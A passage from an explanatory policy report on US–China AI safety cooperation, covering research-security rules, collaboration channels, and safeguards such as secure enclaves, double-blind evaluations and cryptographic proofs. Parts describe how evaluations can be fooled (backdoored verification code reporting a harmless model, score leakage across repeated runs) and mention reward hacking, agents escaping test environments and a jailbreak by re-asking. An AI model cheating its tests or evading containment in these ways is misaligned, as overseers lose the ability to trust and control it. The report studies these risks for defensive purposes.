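Other ties continued after the dispute. Months later, the NeurIPS website still listed organisers from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The Ant Group organiser co-chairs the track on evaluations and datasets, the part of the conference closest to the British researcher's work.

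### Why institutions exclude more people than the law does

A conference's lawyers have good reason to choose the wider list, because reviewing a forbidden paper risks a penalty for the conference, while wrongly turning away a lawful one mostly harms somebody else. Similar mistakes have happened before. In 2019 the publisher and professional body IEEE restricted Huawei researchers, then backed down after Chinese academics protested, according to AFP's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). In 2004 the US government withdrew a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, including Iran and Cuba.

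In all three cases the restriction was public and affected enough people for them to fight it. A professor who quietly decides not to answer an email from Beijing won't provoke a boycott, and neither will a university compliance office that advises against a visit because its staff don't have time to read the rules. Excess caution of this kind could be much more common than public restrictions like the one at NeurIPS, and would be far less likely to be corrected.

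### Conditions on American research money

American researchers also have reason to be cautious about funding. The fundamental research exclusion in export law lets them share work they intend to publish, but a funder can still refuse to pay for it.

The present system of research security (funding conditions, disclosure rules and partner checks) grew out of National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which Donald Trump issued in January 2021, in the last week of his first term. According to a March 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, the memorandum's stated aim was to keep American research open while protecting it from misappropriation. The Biden administration accepted the memorandum's premise and told funding agencies to collect more information from universities and require them to run research-security programmes.

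Several agencies have since added rules. The National Science Foundation now restricts funding for people and institutions involved in what US law calls malign foreign talent recruitment programmes, and requires training in research security. In January 2026 the Education Department opened a website for universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts, and in February it brought in the State Department to help assess them. The Pentagon publishes a list of foreign institutions and talent programmes it considers a problem, which now affects who can get grants. It is known as the Section 1286 list, after the provision that created it.

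The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in September 2025, would go much further. It would forbid federal funding to a university specifically for fundamental research with a "covered entity", a term that includes everything on the Section 1286 list and any Chinese university that does research or other work in support of national defence. Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong seem to qualify because both have won military AI contracts, and several hundred other universities might too. An American team could still legally write an interpretability paper with a Tsinghua student, but could not receive a federal grant specifically for that work.

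The bill was still a proposal in March 2026. It overlaps with the SAFE Research Act, the House committee's bill on the same subject. A third proposal would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with foreign organisations of concern. Congress did not include it in the defence act for 2026.

Researchers can get into difficulty without any new law. On 19 February 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who, according to a House report, had worked on NASA-funded research with a scientist at a Chinese university. US law bars NASA from spending money on cooperation with China. The chairmen also wrote that 31 of the professor's approximately 58 publications acknowledging support from the US Department of Energy involved a Chinese centre on the Entity List. These are allegations,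 and the case is not about AI, but it shows scientists that investigators may later tally papers that seemed routine when published.

### Is there a chilling effect?

Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen very few collaborations, if any, between the United States and China, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university told the publication that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". His own research is public, but he is still careful with Chinese colleagues to avoid scrutiny. He said his department now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

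These accounts are plausible, and they come from both sides of the Pacific if one includes the Chinese scientists who avoided NeurIPS, but they can't show how large the effect is. Journalists writing about a dispute tend to find people who feel strongly about it, and Ren's impression that joint work has nearly vanished does not match the publication counts, at least up to 2021. The missing applicants may have been put off by visa rules or had better offers at home.

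The co-authorship trend doesn't show whether fear reduced collaboration either, because other things changed at the same time. A more convincing study would compare American AI researchers who had co-authors in China before 2018 with similar researchers whose foreign co-authors lived elsewhere. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that investigated many scientists of Chinese descent. If the researchers with co-authors in China stopped working with them faster after that than the other group did with theirs, even on research that no rule restricted, fear would be the most likely explanation.

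### Who still meets, and what they exchange

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Most organised contact between Chinese and Western safety researchers is coordination or something close to it.

The International AI Safety Report is the most official example. The British government's science department led an interim version, published in May 2024, in which 30 countries took part, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and the UN. The report summarises what researchers already know about the risks of advanced AI. Contributors argue over evidence and wording without having to share private tests or models. But Bucknall and colleagues see a risk that governments will push such a review towards conclusions that suit them.

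The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that end in joint statements. At a meeting in Venice, the participants singled out verification as an area for joint research. Such statements can influence what scientists work on next, but they don't contain the research.

Companies have coordinated less directly. Developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, and a think tank under China's industry ministry later published a set of safety commitments signed by leading Chinese developers. Anyone can compare the two documents, but neither requires a company to show its tests to the other side.

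Government testing bodies collaborate much more closely, but their main group does not include China. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have tested models together in a pilot, using Britain's Inspect software and a Singaporean toolkit called Moonshot. The British and American institutes have also tested models jointly. A Chinese team can download Inspect and run the same kind of test, but it will miss the discussions in which institutes work out why their scores differ. Evaluators are most likely to share unpublished methods in those discussions, so members can learn more from them but are also exposed to greater harm if a partner is careless.

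The last column below is a judgement about what usually passes between the participants.

| Channel | Are Chinese researchers included? | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | Yes | Methods and results, and often data or code |
| NeurIPS | Yes, unless they or their institution are under blocking sanctions | Methods, results and datasets, which reviewers see before publication |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Conclusions drawn from published research |
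| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Yes | Conclusions and research priorities |
| Network of AI Safety Institutes | No | Testing methods and results, some of them unpublished |

The British researcher's hacking test would fit best in the last of these, because the institutes already handle material they do not want to publish. Her government can share such a test with Singapore through the network, but not with her Chinese colleague. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 might eventually give American and Chinese officials a separate channel, if it comes to include actual tests.

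## Which safeguards reduce the risk of leakage?

The British researcher has no official network for sending her hacking test to China, but she and her colleague can still limit what leaks from a joint project. They can pick a less sensitive topic, check each other's institutions and withhold the riskiest material. They can also run the test on a sealed computer that neither can see inside, as Google and two outside evaluators did with real secrets in 2026.

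### Choosing a safer topic

Bucknall and colleagues rated four kinds of joint work against their four risks of cooperation. They based the ratings on reasoning about what each kind of work involves, not on records of actual leaks.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
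| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly describe what all sides already know. For example, NAAIMES (2026), a guide from the international network of government testing bodies, covers automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, grades the answers. A Chinese team can follow the guide without seeing anyone's test questions.

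Verification is fairly safe, since checking a claim about a system rarely improves the system. The parties can agree beforehand on what a check may reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Sharing evaluations is riskier because it reveals elicitation techniques and expert knowledge about weapons or hacking. Sharing infrastructure is riskier still because a partner can use the same computers for something else.

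An individual project can be much safer or more dangerous than its area suggests. Inspectors who verify the chips in a data centre may learn how its security works, while a test for biased answers reveals almost nothing. Even protocols carry some risk, since governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues do not treat the ranking of areas as a reason to avoid evaluations.

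Researchers can reduce the risk of leakage by working together on safe topics such as protocols, as companies and governments already do. The main drawback is that a safe topic may not be the one that matters. For example, a British researcher who wants to know whether a Chinese model can break into networks will not find out by agreeing on a reporting standard.

### Checking the partner

Funders and universities usually look at who the partner is and who they work for. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of university research, published recommendations on this in September 2023. Applicants have to consider the questions in the DFG's *Potential Risks of International Cooperation*, such as whether the partner institution does military research and whether someone might systematically intercept research data in the partner's country. They should explain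 in the proposal how they will deal with any risks, and reviewers take this into account.

The DFG deliberately sets no "red lines" for countries, institutions or topics. Its president, Katja Becker, linked this to Germany's constitutional guarantee of research freedom, according to the science news service idw. *Research and Knowledge Security*, from the German cybersecurity research centre ATHENE, describes a similar approach, in which staff weigh the risk of each case against its scientific value. The German Academic Exchange Service's (DAAD) *KIWi Checklist Knowledge Security* (2025) also covers opaque governance and sanctions. Some institutions run background checks on individuals as well. Eight German universities and research organisations that already did so attended a workshop on how to do these checks in spring 2025, according to the University of Jena.

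These checks can catch a partner whose military ties are public, and they help a university stay within the law. But a check on one person, however trustworthy he is, reveals little about the risk of leakage if officials can direct his employer. Hochschule Geisenheim, a small German university, uses its checklist for agreements with Chinese partners to ask its researchers whether they know that the partner can in principle pass research data to state bodies at any time.

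Suppose the British researcher sees a 1 percent chance that her colleague would choose to give her file to the navy, and a separate 10 percent chance that officials would demand it and get it. The total risk is about 10.9 percent, and a perfect background check that cleared him would reduce it only to 10 percent. She would learn more by asking who runs his department's servers, who else can open the files, and whether he needs them.

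A check can also go out of date if the university signs a naval contract the following year. Much of the checking falls on people who are not trained for it. DFG's *Dealing with risks in situations involving international cooperation* emphasises the ethical responsibility of individual researchers, but a computer scientist in Britain or Germany has few means of investigating a laboratory in China.

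### Redaction, staged release and contracts

Redaction means removing the dangerous details from a file before sending it, as evaluators already do with some biological tests. It is effective only as long as the recipient cannot work out those details from the rest of the file or another source. It also works badly for ideas that can be stated in a sentence, such as OpenAI's technique of keeping a model's reasoning between moves.

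With staged release, a researcher shares the least sensitive part first and waits before sharing more. She might send the marking guide, then a few sample tasks, and publish the full question set only after she has replaced it with a new one. She can stop if something goes wrong, but cannot take back what she has already sent.

Confidentiality agreements cover the material that remains. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), AI companies have long relied on strict contracts and "zero-logging", a promise not to record an evaluator's questions. These arrangements depend on trust, and even honest companies can make mistakes. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. That research concerned benchmarks in general, so it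 does not measure how often companies break such contracts.

A contract protects much less well against a state. It deters a breach only if the injured side can discover it, find a court that will hear the case, and win damages from someone who signed. If officials took the British researcher's test from her colleague's university, she would probably never find out. The navy would not have signed anything, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to punish the university for obeying a security request. The British state could likewise obtain files from her university, whatever she had promised her colleague. The DFG asks applicants to consider whether a written agreement might have no legal effect.

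A written agreement is still worth having because many leaks come from carelessness. It can name the people who may open a file, forbid training models on it and set a date for deleting it.

### Testing a model that nobody hands over

In secure joint testing, the developer keeps the model secret and the evaluator keeps the questions secret. The usual tool is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that the computer's owner cannot read it. A test would go roughly like this:

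1. Both sides agree on the software that will run in the enclave and on who will receive the result.
2. One side starts the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, which would change if anyone altered the software. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it approved. This check is called attestation.
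4. If everything matches, the developer sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Sometimes the developer's code must also stay secret, because it can reveal how the model works. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list contains ordinary mathematical operations and nothing that could send data out of the enclave, so the other side can rule out a leak through the hidden code without reading it.

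OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving the work. Neither file was secret, and the outside researchers could see the model's design. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) concluded that the basic research problems had been solved but that the largest models would need a lot more engineering.

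In the 2026 pilot, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model small enough to run on one Nvidia H100 chip. An American evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tested it with confidential reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

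The pilot showed that organisations with something to lose would agree to such a test and could complete it. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, a figure from Nvidia, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. However, their technical report gives no scores for the model and describes no attempt by outsiders to break the secrecy. Google also could not easily rebuild the model from open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect.

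### What 200 questions give away

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, which contains information about both the model and the test. Suppose the British researcher runs 200 private questions on a Chinese developer's unreleased model, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. A result with N possible values can reveal at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

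| What the enclave releases | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Total score, from 0 to 200 | 201 | About 7.7 bits |
| Right or wrong for every question | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

These are upper limits. If both sides were already 90 percent sure that the model would pass, they would learn only about 0.47 bits from the verdict on average.

The limits also apply to each run separately, so repeated runs can reveal more. Ten total scores can reveal up to 76.5 bits, and a developer can design the runs to learn as much as possible. For example, he could submit the normal model and then a version that refuses every question about web servers. If the score falls from 120 to 90, he knows the normal model answered 30 of those questions correctly. Pass-or-fail verdicts add up too. If someone can change the pass mark between runs and the model always gives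 the same answers, eight verdicts are enough to find its exact score, because each verdict can halve the remaining possibilities.

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) describes the same weakness in secret tests that buyers might run on AI products. An enclave prevents leaks while a test is running, but it doesn't stop people from learning about the test afterwards by comparing scores. To limit this, the British researcher would have to cap the number of runs, fix the pass mark in advance and replace the questions from time to time. She could also round the score to the nearest 10 percent, which leaves 11 possible results, so each result reveals at most about 3.5 bits.

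The number of bits shared does not measure how sensitive the information is. Whether a model can break into a power grid takes only one bit to report, but a navy would care about it far more than about 200 bits showing which history questions the model got right. A result can also be more sensitive for one side than the other. From a failing score, the developer might learn little about the test questions, while the British government could learn a lot about the limits of China's best model.

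The calculation covers only what the two sides have agreed to release. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff read and judged the model's responses. A page of text can contain thousands of bits, and if the test concerned hacking, the responses might include working attack programs. To release only a total score, the enclave must also run the grader, so the evaluator needs one that works without human help.

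### Why enclaves are harder to trust between rivals

An enclave can still be spied on. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to cooperate to break its protection, so the guarantee is strong only for users who think such cooperation is unlikely. In the pilot, Google made the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that checked the attestation. AVERI was willing to trust Google that far, but a Chinese developer would have more reason to worry. The processors in both trials came from American companies, and the US government, which the developer may fear most, could put pressure on both the manufacturer and an American cloud company.

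The risk of leakage also depends on who has physical access to the machine. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but recent research gives reasons to doubt this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to one type of enclave, lists two papers from a 2026 security conference, *TEE.fail* and *Battering RAM*, on attacks that use a device placed between the processor and its memory. These attacks require physical access, which a remote hacker lacks but a state can get if the machine is on its territory.

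Enclaves can also fail because of ordinary programming mistakes. The security company Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI and found 28 problems, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to run malicious code while the fingerprint still looked correct. The auditors describe how WhatsApp fixed the problems they highlight, and their findings are a good reason to inspect a system before trusting it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that Nvidia's protected chips depend on Intel or AMD processors in which researchers have found several flaws.

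The largest models need many chips, which gives attackers more to observe. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model's design. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the protection on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips includes encrypted links between chips. This helps in part because it hides the content of messages, but it may not hide their timing.

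The British researcher's hacking test would be harder to run than the pilot's prompts. Her test needs a simulated network for the model to attack, and the whole network would have to fit inside the enclave. Her elicitation method also depends on reading transcripts and trying again, which requires many runs and releases a lot of text. A test of whether the model refuses harmful requests would be a better first attempt because it is simpler and she would lose much less if the enclave failed.

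### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can replace some of this trust in hardware. A developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights that would no longer match if anyone changed the weights. After the model answers a question, the developer produces a proof that the answer came from a model matching the commitment. If the proof is zero-knowledge, others can check it without learning the weights.

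Such proofs take much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Making one proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.36 seconds. The proof was only 183 kilobytes.

Proving time is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM on a smaller model. At those rates, if the 200-question test produced 1,000 tokens per question, proving the whole test would take roughly 50 to 80 minutes with Sable and about 54 hours with zkLLM. Part of the improvement comes from a faster chip. Sable is not yet zero-knowledge, so it would not keep a model secret. A competing system, FlashProve, is zero-knowledge and takes a similar amount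 of time.

Ordinary processors are far slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens a minute for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters. At that rate, the same test would take more than two days. A hacking test in which an agent writes millions of tokens would take much longer on any of these systems.

Faster methods give up some protection. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check, but it relies on assumptions about how models differ rather than on established cryptography. The proofs also include a sample of the model's weights, which a developer might not want a rival to see.

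A proof of this kind protects the model but not the test, because the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. It would be useful for a public test, or to show that a company tested the same model it later released, but it does not show that the test was any good.

Researchers are also working on proofs about training. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 16 to 131 seconds to prove part of the computation for a 512-token sample, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Developers train on trillions of tokens, so the method could check only a tiny fraction of them.

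### Hardware built for verification

Ordinary AI chips can already support enclaves, but some researchers want hardware designed for checks between parties that distrust each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device to guarantee that each side learns only the final result of an evaluation. The developer would not see the questions, so it would have more difficulty training a model to behave well only on the test. The device could also confirm that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training, for example to track how the model's abilities changed.

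Such a device could help to enforce an agreement between governments, for example by recording how much computing a developer used for training. However, Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for checking computing use are at an early stage. The hardware would have to withstand tampering by a state that keeps it in its own buildings for years. The researchers suggest backing it up with other measures, such as spot checks on chip shipments. Designing the device together could also teach each side about the other's chips, which is one reason they do not rate all the risks of verification as minimal.

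### Neutral hosts and open code

Using a machine in a third country would address some of the distrust. The 2024 team argued that anyone could host an enclave, because neither side has to trust the owner of the cloud account. The party that starts the enclave gains only the power to turn it off. Given the newer physical attacks, the two sides would still be wise to choose a host that neither expects to help the other.

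If Singapore hosted the British researcher's test, Singaporean officials could reach the machine, but Chinese and British officials could not. The chips would probably still be American. The Chinese developer would also have to send the model's weights to Singapore, and under China's draft export rules, installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export. Keeping the machine in China would avoid the export but put the researcher's questions within reach of the Chinese state.

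A permanent shared facility could go further. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an international research cluster with built-in verification tools, similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The facility is still a proposal, and it would bring back the risk that a partner uses the computers for something else.

Both sides need to know what the machine is running, wherever it is. If the source code is public and the software builds the same way every time, each side can compile it independently and compare fingerprints. One honest person who gets a different result is enough to expose a substitution. Independent compilation was not fully possible in the Google pilot, because building part of the system required private signing keys. The lowest layers, inside the processor, are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are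 the same for every customer, which makes them hard to use against just one.

Open code can still contain a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues worry that a rival that helps write verification software could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. For example, a developer might use the flaw to submit a harmless model while the software reported the fingerprint of a dangerous one. They recommend open development with large rewards for people who find flaws. Rewards bring in more reviewers, but an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret. OpenMined says that more than 400 people around the world have contributed to PySyft, the software used in both pilots. They could help find a backdoor, but any one of them could also have written it.

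### Matching safeguards to the work

A sealed test suits evaluations best because a fixed program can use the secret questions and release only a score. It can also help with some interpretability work, for example by letting a foreign researcher send a program into an enclave to examine a model's internal activity without receiving the weights. But the sensitive information might be the finding about how models reason, and no enclave can protect that once the other side has learned it. Sealed tests may also be too slow for incident data, because negotiating one could take weeks and a warning may have to go out within hours.

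The entries below are judgements, and "in use" does not mean that a safeguard works well against a state.

| Safeguard | Evaluation methods | Interpretability findings | Incident data | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer topic | Share tests of bias, false answers and refusals | Share explanations of one model's errors | Agree on definitions and report forms | In use |
| Partner checks | Do them before sending any private part | Do them before sending unpublished drafts or code | Choose and check contacts before an emergency | In use |
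| Redaction and staged release | Send the framework and samples, and keep questions and transcripts | Send results before training details; little help with a simple idea | Send the warning first and the flaw after the repair | In use |
| Contracts | Limit careless reuse | Limit early publication and careless reuse | Limit who sees company records | In use, but weak against a state |
| Secure joint testing | Best choice for private questions and a closed model | Can examine hidden weights, but cannot protect the finding | Could search private logs for agreed traces once the emergency is over | Tested with real secrets, but not between rivals |
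| Cryptographic proofs | Show which model gave the answers, though the developer sees the questions | Could confirm a measurement on hidden weights | Could show that nobody changed a log after a certain time, but not that it was true | Tested in research |
| Special verification hardware | Could confirm that tests took place during training | Little use so far | Could record what a machine ran | Proposed |
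| Neutral host with open code | Makes a sealed test easier for both sides to accept | Useful for joint experiments on shared models | Could hold logs that both sides need to examine | Parts tested; no shared cluster yet |

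## Should safety research be shared with a military rival?

No safeguard stops every leak, so somebody still has to decide whether the benefits of sharing outweigh what a rival learns. Specialists disagree about this even for ordinary science. In November 2026, experts with differing views on whether the United States should be more open or more closed to China in scientific discovery set them out in Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*

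### What people propose to share

The most restrictive position is to share almost nothing technical. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which backs the SAFE Research Act, comes close to this position. If military-civil fusion turns even basic findings into weapons, as the committee believes, then the contents of a particular file hardly matter. Threat assessments add to the case. *Red Lines* (2026), for example, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat. On that view, help that makes those systems work better looks like help for an adversary.

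RAND supports sharing governance practices but is wary of sharing technical methods. The topics it considers safer include risk-management frameworks, "red lines" that mark when a model's behaviour becomes alarming, and lessons from setting up a safety institute. RAND thinks Americans could also learn from China. As of January 2025, when RAND was writing, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea.

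At that time China had no official national body for AI safety. A month later several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. However, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not seem to be set up to test models. It is therefore a reasonable partner for the talks RAND has in mind but a poor one for joint testing.

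Others would share selected technical work. Bucknall and colleagues take this view of AI safety, and Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, apply a similar idea to American science as a whole. Wagner and Simon want scientists, research-security officers and government liaisons to sort research into risk categories, the highest of which would rule out collaboration. Researchers could then consult the categories instead of guessing what vague federal advice means. In an earlier paper for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, Simon and Wagner (2025) argued that China now leads in much of science, so blanket closure would prevent the United States from seeing what Chinese scientists are doing.

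The most open position is that safety research should be published by default, because an accident with a Chinese model could harm people anywhere. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, leaned this way when it sought to have best practices "globally adopted to the greatest extent possible" (quoted by RAND). But best practices are a narrower category than research, and supporters of open publication still have to decide how to handle working attack tools.

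### Is safety talk a way to hold China back?

Many Chinese officials and commentators question the West's motives for warning about AI. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports a claim that the Communist Party regards such warnings as Western paranoia or "a containment strategy designed to hold China back". ChinaTalk considers this too simple, but the suspicion is easy to find in public. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, urged American developers to slow down. The state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. On the podcast, Kendra Schaefer says this is because China will not accept the idea that its own progress is the problem.

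A Chinese reader could find support for the suspicion in Amodei's essay, which also calls for keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Someone who asks for help with safety while trying to restrict the other side's chips will have trouble convincing it that the two are unrelated, even if they sincerely believe in both.

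Chinese institutions are asking for technical cooperation. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, also chairs a national working group on AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, has proposed cross-border evaluations under a UN framework (AI Safety in China).

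These requests concern evaluations, which RAND would be cautious about sharing. Mutual recognition might not require countries to share test questions, since each could publish its procedure and keep the questions private. But each country would then have to trust scores it could not reproduce. Mutual recognition would also appeal to Chinese companies, which could sell abroad without repeating every test.

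### Would China find the result anyway?

Withholding a finding achieves little if Chinese researchers are about to discover it themselves. Analysts usually judge how soon that would be by the gap between the two countries' best models. AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July 2026, ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* mentioned estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from a model like Anthropic's Mythos.

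These figures measure finished models, so they are a poor guide to what researchers know. A laboratory can understand a method well and still trail because it has too few chips. Qian identifies advanced chips and memory as China's main constraint. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) similarly found that Chinese developers still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, which they accessed through offshore partners.

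Chinese safety papers are more direct evidence. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). An earlier Concordia report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), gave an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months. Output may have almost quadrupled in two years, but the comparison is rough because it compares two single months with an average, and Concordia may have changed what it counts. The counts also do not show how many papers contain something that American researchers have not already found.

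Some American and Chinese safety research covers the same ground. One example is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended. OpenAI identified it as a primary cause of the Hugging Face break-in. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* recounts that Alibaba's Qwen team had published a paper on the problem a month before the break-in, which concluded that nobody could simply patch it. Alibaba already knew that agents cheat on their tests, so American researchers would have kept nothing from it by withholding that general idea.

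Rediscovery is likely to be slower for work that no company or state laboratory wants. According to ChinaTalk, independent AI safety research in China has "basically no money", whereas Western philanthropists give the field an estimated $250–600 million a year. Shanghai AI Lab, which produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, also builds its own models. A researcher there has a good chance of finding a better way to train a chatbot, but may be less able to spend three years on an odd theory about how models deceive people.

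Quick rediscovery does not by itself justify sharing a result. Suppose Chinese researchers would find the result in *r* months without help. Sharing it now gives them its safety benefit and its military value *r* months early. If each month of early access reduces accident risk by *b* and harms the United States by *h*, measured in the same units, the net value of sharing is *r*(*b* − *h*). When *h* is larger than *b*, this value is negative, and a smaller *r* only brings it closer to zero.

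How soon China would find a result on its own can change the decision to share it if sharing also brings a benefit that does not depend on that time, such as a working relationship. Suppose sharing brings a benefit *b* and a harm *h* for each of the *r* months until China would have found the result, and the relationship is worth *t*. Sharing is then worth *r*(*b* − *h*) + *t*. With invented values of 3 for *b*, 5 for *h* and 6 for *t*, that is +2 if China would find the result in two months and −18 if it would take a year. So a researcher who wants to build trust would do best to start with results that the other side has nearly reached.

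### What is a lead of a few months worth?

The formula gives equal weight to every month. If AI progress speeds up, as RAND thinks it may, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability. For example, if scores on some measure of ability double every four months, a developer six months ahead scores about 2.8 times as high as its rival, compared with eight times as high if scores double every two months.

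Amodei values the lead because it gives American companies time to be cautious. In the passage Qian quotes, he writes that if these companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. By this reasoning, a six-month lead lets American companies spend up to six months on extra testing. A leaked technique that saved Chinese developers two weeks would cut that time by about a twelfth.

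It is much less clear how large the lead has to be. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington and found no one with a clear answer. American policymakers seem to assume that a larger lead is always better. On that assumption, the United States will never be far enough ahead to share anything that might narrow the gap, whatever the benefit. A policymaker who objects to sharing because of the lead ought to be able to say what the lead is for and how large it must be for that purpose.

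The source of the lead also matters. Qian points to chips and to the difficulty Chinese laboratories have in attracting researchers from the United States when they pay roughly an eighth as much. Explaining why one model gives biased answers would not change either of these, but a discovery that let developers train a model with half the computing power would weaken the advantage in chips. Safety research occasionally contributes to such savings, as the work that led from induction heads to H3 shows.

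Even a long lead does not protect Americans from an accident in China. If American researchers use a six-month lead to work out how to keep agents inside a test environment, Chinese agents will be just as likely to escape until Chinese developers learn how to contain them too. Anyone who defends the lead as time for safety work therefore has to consider sharing at least the results that keep accidents from spreading.

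### Will a safer rival be bolder?

RAND's concern that more reliable AI could encourage bolder use assumes that Chinese developers would adopt the research shared with them. Published evidence suggests that many do not prioritise safety testing, or at least do not disclose the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result tied to that model, and only nine had one by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

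The safeguards can be weak. ASPI reports AISI's finding that a user could get around DeepSeek's restrictions on cyberattacks by asking again. Outside help might do a lot of good, because there is so much to fix. But the company may already know how to do better and have chosen to spend its money elsewhere, in which case another paper on safeguards would change little.

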